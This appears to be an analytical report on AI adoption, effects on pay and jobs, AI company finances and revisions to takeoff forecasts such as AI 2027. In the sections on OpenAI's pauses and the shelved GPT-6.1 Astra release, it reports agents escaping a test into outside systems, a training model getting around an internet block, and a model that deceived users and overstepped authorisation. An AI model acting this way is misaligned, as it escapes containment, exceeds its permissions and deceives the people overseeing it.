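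The real American economy is nearly as lopsided. Only 0.9% of firms have 250 or more employees, but they employ 56% of workers, and more than half of all firms have fewer than five employees. Large firms also use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed extra questions that the Census Bureau added to its survey between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of roughly 10%. The share of firms using AI was again 18%, but it rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

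The wording of survey questions also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about "any of its business functions", which includes functions such as marketing and accounts. Manufacturing's reported adoption rate immediately rose by 7.5 percentage points, to about two and a half times its old level, although factories' use of AI had presumably not changed much.

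The answer can also depend on who gives it. Allen suggests that senior executives may feel pressure to report AI use because it makes the company look efficient. But some employees have used AI without telling their managers. About a tenth of respondents to the Census Bureau's question didn't know whether their business used it.

### Hours of use

Hours of use are a better measure of how much work has changed than the number of people who use AI for their jobs, which counts someone who edits one email a month the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the past week, and it assisted with 6.3% of working hours, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Workers estimated that it saved them 2.2% of their hours. Allen's comparison of the surveys in late 2025 found that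 only 12% used it every day.

If these estimates are right, work that takes an hour with AI would have taken about an hour and 21 minutes without it (2.2 ÷ 6.3 ≈ 0.35 hours saved per hour of AI-assisted work). These self-reports are rough, and developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed.

The calculation also shows that a takeoff depends little on more people using existing AI. If AI assisted with every working hour and saved the same 21 minutes each time, people would get about 35% more done. That one-time gain would be huge by ordinary standards, but it is less than two years' growth at the 19% a year in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. The economic part of a takeoff would need AI that saves far more time per hour or does the work alone.

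The time workers save by using generative AI has risen gradually so far. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that it was 1.6% of working hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.2% a year later. That increase would add about half a percentage point to a year's productivity growth if workers spent all the extra time on useful work, but some probably took longer breaks instead.

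In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow". They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which of those AI helped with. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI. But among the people who did a given task, the share using AI for it never exceeded 70%, and Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) adds that this share reached 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks.

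Firms that use AI also tend to use it narrowly. Bonney's team found that 57% of them used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Of the firms whose employees used generative AI, 85% used it for writing or editing.

OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top tenth of its business customers generate 8.3 times as much AI output per user as typical ones, and that the gap is widening. Output is a crude measure of value, since an agent can generate a lot of text and still fail at its task. But if these firms turn out to be more productive, competition should push others to follow them, so the average firm's current use may be a poor guide to how fast firms could adopt AI.

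### Effects on pay and jobs

The most careful study of how chatbots have affected workers' pay comes from Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to official records of earnings and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect, including accountants, software developers and customer support staff. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers said the tools made them more productive.

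Humlum and Vestergaard then compared how much adopters' earnings changed with how much they changed for similar people who hadn't adopted. If adopters' pay rose by 6% and everyone else's by 5%, they would estimate an effect of 1%. They found no effect on earnings or hours. According to FlowingData (2025), the first version of the study ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The 2026 version rules out effects larger than 2%.

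The content of people's work did change. Employers created new tasks, such as checking AI output and connecting AI to other systems. Some adopters moved into better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful, but too few did so to affect average earnings.

The study is good evidence that a technology can spread through offices for two years without changing anybody's pay much. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, because the Danish records end in December 2024, before most firms had tried agents that carry out whole tasks. The method would also miss any effect that was equal for adopters and non-adopters. If AI made all accountants slightly cheaper to replace, pay could fall by the same amount in both groups, and the study would show no effect.

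More recent American figures do show a change in employment. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US that compares white-collar employment with its 2005–2019 growth trend. The United States has about 31.9 million of these jobs, 1.5 million fewer than that trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the shortfall came mostly from people not being hired, rather than from layoffs.

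AI may explain part of the decline, but there are good reasons to doubt that it explains all of it. When the decline began, ChatGPT was five months old and few firms had used it. As the researchers point out, interest rates had also risen, and companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back. The gap is also hard to explain with AI alone. It is about 4.5% of white-collar jobs, so AI would have to save those workers about 4.5% of their hours, roughly twice the national average of 2.2%, and employers would have to turn nearly all of that time into unfilled jobs. The first is plausible because office workers use AI more than most people, but the second seems unlikely.

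Surveys of employers don't show AI replacing much human work yet. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports national Census figures showing that about 10% of American firms that use AI had replaced an employee's task with it, and 16% had replaced existing software or equipment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that AI had led to job cuts in only 2% of firms, but cuts were more common among firms that used AI in more of their functions and invested more in it, so that share could rise as adoption deepens.

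Employers generally don't report hiring fewer beginners, either. The Strada Institute surveyed nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters in spring 2026. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% said their entry-level hiring had increased in 2025 and 13% said it had fallen, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). The survey gives a small company that hired two graduates the same weight as a bank that stopped hiring 500, so it conflicts less with the Burning Glass figures than it might appear to. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed.

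Jobs are more likely to disappear in call centres, where the work consists of conversations, most mistakes do little harm, and a chatbot can transfer customers it can't help to a person. Even so, the first version of the Danish study found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, including customer support, according to FlowingData.

A fall in call-centre employment in a rich country could have causes other than AI. Companies have long moved this work to cheaper countries such as the Philippines, where the industry employs well over a million people. Even a worldwide fall could come partly from better websites and apps, which let customers solve problems without calling.

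### Why firms hold back

The official surveys don't list unreliability as a separate reason for not using AI, so they don't show how many firms avoid AI mainly because of it. The table compares the reasons given by American businesses with no plans to use AI and by medium-sized European businesses. The American figures, from Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, are for North Carolina, which closely follows the national average on the main measures of adoption. The European figures are from Markeviciute's *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (2026). Firms could give more than one reason.

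| Reason for not using AI | North Carolina firms with no plans to use it | EU firms with 50 to 249 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable, or not useful | 63% | 2.1% |
| Lack of knowledge or expertise | 22% | 10.5% |
| Privacy or security | 22% | 8.0% |
| Unclear legal consequences | | 7.5% |
| Lack of suitable data | | 6.5% |
| Doesn't work with existing systems | | 6.4% |
| Cost | 7% | 5.7% |
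| Lack of skilled workers | 6% | |
| Ethical concerns | | 3.5% |

The European percentages are low because they are shares of all firms of that size, including those that already use AI and those that have never considered it. Among EU firms that considered AI and decided against it, 70% cited a lack of expertise, 54% cited legal uncertainty, and only 18% thought it wouldn't be useful, according to the AI Council at BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*. The American answers include many very small businesses, and a roofer with two employees, for example, may be right that AI doesn't apply to the work.

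On these figures, the law and a lack of skills hold firms back much more than cost does. Habit is harder to measure, but Bick's team found signs of it. Workers who used AI for one task were more likely to use it for their other tasks, and people with longer experience used it for more tasks. People who have learned to use AI for one obvious purpose apparently find further uses easily, which would make adoption deepen over time even if the models stayed the same.

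Some of the other answers may be partly about errors. A firm that worries about legal consequences may be worried about liability for the AI's mistakes, and a firm that lacks expertise may have nobody who could spot them. Bick's team also notes that use is low in some work that involves care or safety, where liability may discourage it. Most firms without AI give other reasons for not having started, but the surveys don't show that reliability is unimportant.

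People who build agents give a very different answer. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025), 38% of respondents ranked core technical performance as their biggest challenge, a category that includes reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users. Compliance came first for 17% and governance for 3%. These respondents work mostly on technical problems, which may lead them to underrate legal ones, and their answers are about a year old. But they have tried to make agents do real work, which most of the businesses in the official surveys haven't.

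Teams got agents into use by limiting the harm an error could do. An agent that looks for faults in a company's software, for example, writes a report for an engineer and can't change the live system. Others work only in a separate test environment until their changes pass a set of checks, or serve only the company's own employees, who are likely to notice a mistake. In 68% of cases, the agent took no more than ten steps before a person intervened. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which tested agents in a simulated workplace, links these precautions to the gaps it found in models' abilities.

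Errors compound over a long chain of steps, so supervising agents closely is sensible, but it also limits how much labour they can save. This is roughly what the sceptical argument predicts. Skills, law and habit seem to determine mostly whether a firm starts using AI, while reliability determines how much work it hands over. The low share of firms using AI is therefore poor evidence for the sceptical argument, and the small share of hours saved is better evidence.

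### Patel's argument

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that AI hasn't spread further through firms because it can't do their work, rather than because firms are slow to adopt it. He calls diffusion lag "cope for missing capabilities".

Patel argues that nearly every job requires judgement and context that people acquire as they work. What a person needs to know changes from day to day, so a company can't automate even one job by training a fixed set of skills into a model. But he thinks firms would very quickly adopt an AI that learned from experience as people do, because it would be easier to bring up to speed than a new employee. He expects such AI within a decade or two, and thinks people underestimate how much it would change.

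Software development, where AI now writes most code, fits this account well. But programmers are also used to new tools and face few legal barriers, so we can't tell from their example whether AI spread quickly because it is capable or because it was easy to adopt.

The survey by Bick's team found that, for any given task, people with access to the same models differ widely in whether they use them. This is a problem for the strong version of Patel's claim, because if missing capability were the only obstacle, these people should mostly make the same choice. Clerical workers use AI less than researchers would expect from their tasks, perhaps because of privacy rules or a lack of technical skill. Similarly, hardly any ChatGPT users manually switched to its better "thinking" models, although these models were available.

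Patel could answer that these differences persist only because the benefit is small. If AI saves a few minutes on a report, it doesn't matter much whether a worker uses it, but few employers would ignore software that could write, check and send the report on its own. The spread of hybrid corn supports this, since farmers switched fastest where the gain was largest. On this view, better AI would shorten the lag, so capability and diffusion aren't rival explanations.

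That seems about right for ordinary office work. It implies that the gradual growth in today's surveys is a bad guide to how fast firms would adopt an AI that could learn a whole job. It also doesn't support the view that AI is already close to that point, since slow uptake outside programming is then a sign of what the models still can't do. Where mistakes are dangerous, however, even a capable system would take longer to adopt, because somebody has to establish that it is safe.

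### Driverless cars

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Karpathy took his perfect demonstration ride around 2014. The cars didn't carry passengers in large numbers until about a decade after that ride. They now give hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars are involved in roughly 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas.

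On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch of road closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued city rides. Waymo has also issued several safety recalls to correct software faults.

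By Waymo's figures, its cars have a better average record than human drivers, but they still fail in ways that almost no person would. Regulators have reason to care about both. If a person drives through a police roadblock, the police can deal with that driver alone. Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault in one may be present in all of them, and it can be sensible to stop the whole fleet. A company that replaced thousands of employees with copies of one model would run the same risk.

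Driverless cars are the sceptics' best example of how long reliability can take, but they are weaker evidence that AI must become almost perfect before anyone will let it work unsupervised. Waymo expanded first on city streets, where its cars had become dependable enough, and lost access to freeways when the cars were not dependable enough there. Customers and regulators accepted a system with known faults once it had driven enough miles and they could restrict where it drove.

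### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

Ten years after Hinton's forecast, American hospitals are training more radiologists than ever, with a record 1,478 training places for 2026, according to *crux research graph*, an anonymous compilation of evidence on AI and professional jobs. The compilation also reports that the number of practising radiologists grew by 12% between 2010 and 2022, although half of that period came before the forecast. Their pay has risen by almost half since 2015. In 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly.

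American regulators had cleared 1,104 AI devices for radiology by the end of 2025, according to the same compilation, but all of them assist a doctor rather than work alone. The radiologist still signs the report and is legally responsible for it. The number of scans to read also rose by about a quarter between 2018 and 2025, so a tool that saved radiologists time wouldn't necessarily have put any of them out of work.

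Hinton was wrong partly because a tool that finds one kind of abnormality can't do the work of a doctor who has to notice any abnormality on a scan, and partly because radiologists do more than read scans. They also discuss cases with other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and perform some procedures. Waymo could replace the driver because driving was nearly the whole job and the company could take responsibility for the result. To do without radiologists, a hospital would need AI that covered the full range of scans, a track record long enough to satisfy a regulator about its rare errors, and someone else to take responsibility for a missed tumour.

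## Whether slow adoption or failures would slow capability growth

Slow adoption would slow capability growth only if it left AI companies short of money for chips or of the experience they need to make models reliable. Hospitals, for example, could keep employing radiologists for decades without slowing AI research. The models' failures could slow research more directly if companies have to interrupt training because of them.

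### Money for chips

In November 2026, shortly before it first sold shares to the public, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from about $1.4 billion a year earlier. It also disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, almost all for computing. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. But revenue growth slowed from 144% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third, as Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* reports.

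Anthropic grew this fast while AI assisted with only about 6% of Americans' working hours, so an AI company can earn a lot before AI has spread through the economy. Much of the growth came from existing customers, who by September 2026 were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic told investors demand had consistently exceeded its computing power. A shortage of chips therefore seems to have limited its sales more than customers' caution did.

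If sales did grow more slowly, the company would have less to spend on chips. Suppose it always spends the same share of its revenue on computing. The table shows how long it would take to get ten times as much computing power. The last column assumes that prices fall by 30% a year, the historical rate according to Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

| Revenue growth per quarter | Time to tenfold computing power, constant prices | Time if prices fall 30% a year |
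|---|---|---|
| 144% | 8 months | 7 months |
| 47% | 18 months | 15 months |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 6 years | 3.1 years |

If growth fell from 47% a quarter to 20%, the tenfold rise would take 20 months longer at constant prices and 11 months longer at falling prices. Todd found that computing costs rose about 30% over four months in 2026, so constant prices may now be the better assumption, or even an optimistic one.

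Investors can make up for slow sales, at least for a while. Anthropic's computing costs were 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% a year later. If it went back to 201%, it could buy about 3.7 times as much computing power with no increase in sales. If revenue then grew 20% a quarter and prices stayed constant, the tenfold rise would take 17 months instead of 38. With revenue starting at $17 billion a quarter, computing costs would exceed revenue by about $180 billion over those 17 months. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sales in November brought in more than $100 billion. It could therefore just about afford to do this once, before salaries and other costs, if enough chips were available.

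AI companies have often spent far more than they earned. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Anthropic's computing costs greatly exceeded its revenue over the past three years. OpenAI had $13 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs in 2025, according to a leaked financial statement cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. But Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had about $132 billion, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

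This can't continue if investors lose confidence. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. To reach that from its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would have to grow by 50% to 60% a year. That is much slower than its recent growth, so investors had already allowed for a big slowdown, though not a standstill. They have since valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, which presumably requires more revenue. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that many investors worry about a bubble, and that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since early October.

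*7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers could leave at any time. But Anthropic can't cancel most of its largest computing contracts. A collapse in sales could ruin the company, but the chips would still exist, and a rival could rent them. A smaller fall in sales might free chips for research. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, while at least two-thirds went on training, research and internal use.

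Changes in revenue also take time to affect the supply of chips. Anthropic usually books computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, so disappointing sales in early 2027 would mostly mean fewer chips in 2028. A fast takeoff that began in early 2027 could be over by then, especially if it came mainly from better software. Slow adoption is a better reason to expect that a takeoff will start late, or that it will take years if it needs many more chips.

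### Experience from real use

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that models can learn much valuable work only by doing it, so progress would depend on adoption. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 supports part of this argument. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures.

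The tests OpenAI had written in advance weren't enough, so experience did matter, but the company didn't need millions of customers to get it. A company can learn a lot from its own staff, especially about the work they do every day. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. OpenAI reports that attendance fell as agents became good at solving such problems, and that one team has stopped holding them.

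Wide use has a bigger advantage in finding rare failures. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake once in 100,000 tasks. A company whose staff give it 1,000 tasks a day would see the mistake about once every 100 days, whereas customers giving it a million tasks a day would see it about ten times a day. This difference matters a great deal for a system that prescribes drugs, but much less for AI research, where a mistake that rare might set somebody's work back by an afternoon.

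An AI company also learns little about hospital records or building permits from using its models internally. It can write tests for such work, but the tests may miss serious faults, as Epic's tests of its sepsis tool did. Experience from wide use therefore seems necessary for reliability in much of the economy, but probably not in AI research.

### Erdil and Barnett's case for broad automation

This distinction matters less if a takeoff would start outside AI research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, 2025) argues that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work. American labour productivity rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.4 percentage points of that to private and public research. About half the growth came from giving workers more and better equipment.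 The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating ordinary jobs should be worth far more than automating research.

Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to master most ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's work. They went through 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job and judged that abstract reasoning would be enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others required skills such as handling tissue samples, using laboratory equipment and directing long studies. An AI that could do all this could also do most other jobs, so they expect several disruptive waves of automation before AI transforms science. They think an explosion in AI software alone is unlikely, because a shortage of experiments would hold back research.

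On this view, AI's failures in ordinary work would be a serious obstacle to takeoff. AI would speed up progress mainly by working throughout the economy, including in the factories that make chips, and it couldn't do that while people had to check all its work.

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why AI companies might automate their own research early, including research's tolerance of failed attempts, light regulation, salaries high enough to justify running expensive models, and years of the companies' own code to train on. It adds that governments competing for power might want to automate AI, chip design and military research first, even if automating ordinary work would contribute more to economic growth.

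The growth statistics show where economic value has come from, not what limits the improvement of AI models. Medical science is also a poor guide to AI research, because people do AI research almost entirely at computers. Erdil and Barnett have a stronger argument when they say that research requires judgement and persistence as well as reasoning. Models still showed weak judgement in METR's latest tests.

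They also pointed out that automating parts of research, including much of the programming, had never caused a dramatic acceleration. A commenter on the reply objected that coding agents had only just become good. That objection looks stronger now that METR has found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. So far, AI has changed work at AI companies much more than in most other offices, the opposite of the order Erdil and Barnett expected. However, agents still mostly assist AI researchers, and Erdil and Barnett were writing about AI that replaces researchers.

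### OpenAI's pauses

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research systems. During a test of their hacking skills, agents had also escaped and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI soon restored the service with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, on its newest models intended for release.

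The disruption continued after the pause ended. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that the new security measures had caused great cost and delay. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. If that applied to everything a company ran, the same chips would do 17% less work. But Erdil and Barnett estimate that computing power for AI experiments grows three to four times a year, and at threefold growth a company would make up the loss in two months.

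On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted work on the model to more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while that used by other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the work OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Research lost about 2% if an hour of substitute computing on another model was worth as much as an hour on Astra, about 9% if it was worth half as much, and 15% if it was worth nothing.

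The figures cover one week and only reinforcement learning, and they start after the sharp fall in July. They are good evidence that restricting one class of models leaves most of a company's research capacity in use. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that the company wanted the restriction to work. The figures are much weaker evidence about restricting every capable model, since researchers would then have nothing comparable to switch to.

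OpenAI soon had to impose a broader pause. On 20 September, a research model in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most powerful models until 1 October. Together, the two pauses lasted less than four weeks, or about 7% of a year.

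### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to make a model persistent without also making it more likely to overstep its limits. This supports the sceptics' premise that reliability doesn't automatically improve with capability, and can get worse.

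The failure delayed customers' access more than it delayed research. Digital Trends reports in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* that OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model for later versions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after the planned date for GPT-6.1.

### How much pauses could add up to

A pause delays a takeoff by the length of the pause, however fast research is going. If AI made research ten times as fast, a two-week pause would hold up work that used to take 20 weeks, but the takeoff would still finish only two weeks later. Repeated checks would cause a longer delay. If a takeoff required six generations of models, and each needed a month of safety testing before it could help build the next, testing alone would take six months.

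Companies might test less than that if they feared falling behind. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some releases, but neither was stopping. Anthropic has delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns. But in Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

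Some forecasts leave out deliberate delays. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) make predictions conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible, so any pauses would have to be added to their dates.

### Using models before customers trust them

Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A company can accept more failures from a model that only its own staff use, because they know its weaknesses and can often undo its mistakes. Models could therefore do a lot of AI research long before banks or hospitals would trust them.

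People outside the company would then find it hard to tell how far AI had advanced, because released products and adoption figures could suggest slow progress while the unreleased models improved quickly. The company would still need revenue, but it could earn it from older, better-tested models. Its researchers would also gain experience with the new models before anyone else could use them, and this advantage could compound, according to The Rundown AI.

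A model's failures can do harm even before the company releases it. In the incidents that led to both of OpenAI's pauses, unreleased agents reached outside systems during training or testing. Customers' caution can't prevent such failures, so any delay would have to come from the company's own safeguards or from rules that apply before release.

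## Scenarios and forecasts, and how they have fared

Forecasts are weaker evidence than trials or company data because they combine measurements with guesses about things nobody has measured, but they can eventually be checked against what happened. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, long enough ago to check its early predictions, and the team behind it has since published several revisions.

### The AI 2027 scenario

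*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI that can do AI research. Each of its models helps build the next.

| Date in the scenario | What AI can do | Algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Agents run errands and write code, but often bungle the work | |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems but needs close management | 1.5 times |
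| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best research engineers, but is worse than most of OpenBrain's scientists at choosing experiments | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 does all the coding, better than people | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better than any person at AI research | 50 times |

In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, less than a year after AI takes over the coding. The scenario still includes bottlenecks to research. In March 2027, copies of Agent-3 at the fictional company OpenBrain do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times as fast. But algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, and overall AI progress about twice as fast, because experiments need chips and the AI is still poor at choosing which experiments to run.

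The agents begin unreliable and become dependable within about two years. Agent-1 is like a "scatterbrained employee", so people break a day's work into small pieces for it. OpenBrain then trains its models on a growing set of difficult tasks, and once coding is automated, AI builds more training tasks for the skills it still lacks. But people never catch up with checking the agents' work. They need several days to verify what Agent-3 does in one day, so they let Agent-2 do much of the supervision. In this story, the need for checking hardly slows a fast takeoff but makes it more dangerous.

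The scenario requires very little adoption outside OpenBrain. The company keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself, and bureaucracy slows the Pentagon's use of even the older models. The public first gets a cheap AI remote worker in July 2027, when most of OpenBrain's researchers can no longer contribute anything useful.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, explains that the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years, though the lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a somewhat later median by the time they published. The year in the title was never the team's average expectation, and a forecaster's most likely year can be earlier than the median. If a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and less in any later year, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2029.

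### Later dates in December 2025

The team's main milestone is now the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The table gives the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought there was a 50% chance of reaching it.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
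| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The forecast dates at the start of 2026 followed a major revision. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the team's previous model had. In the most direct comparison, which uses Lifland's central estimates, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

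| Reason for the change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | about 2 years |
| Companies' computing power and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power, which the old model ignored | about 1 year |
| Other estimates, mostly about time horizons | about 1 year |

Most of the delay came from correcting the old forecasting model, which had neglected that ideas get harder to find and also contained a bug. Only 0.6 years of it came from disappointing AI results, specifically slow growth in METR's 80% time horizon.

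Sceptics drew stronger conclusions from the new dates than this breakdown supports. In November 2025, after Kokotajlo said his dates were slipping, Marcus concluded in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AI able to do almost everything people can would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of a Guardian story, quotes the risk expert Malcolm Murray, who thought many people were moving their dates back because they had noticed how uneven AI's performance was. That may be true of other forecasters, but it explains little of this revision. The 80% horizon, the one measure of reliability that contributed to the delay, began to grow quickly again within months.

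### Earlier dates in 2026

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the actual change in each measure with the predicted change. They had predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

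How accurate the forecast looks depends partly on which version of it is used. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the team's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had published, which contained an error.

If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the one-year takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would lengthen the takeoff to two years, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. By August they had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%.

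The April revision came mainly from new time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. An agent with a one-hour horizon needs 11 doublings to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. That takes five years at the old rate and three years and eight months at the new one.

Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. No one knows the right threshold. In December he had written that he wasn't sure whether a horizon of one month would be enough or one of 100 years would be needed.

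To rely less on this threshold, Lifland and colleagues added a simpler method in August. It uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months until automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. Those estimates give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. The result is sensitive to the inputs.

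| Uplift now | Doubling time | Months until automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 |
| 2 | 3.6 months, from surveys of Anthropic's staff | 15 |
| 1.2, the higher estimate from METR's second developer trial | 5 months | 33 |

The team's stated uncertainty was much wider than these differences. Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving before June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

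### The November revision

In November, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, and this moved the forecasts much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, about five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone than the automated coder, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

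Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The team responded partly by discarding the simulations that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

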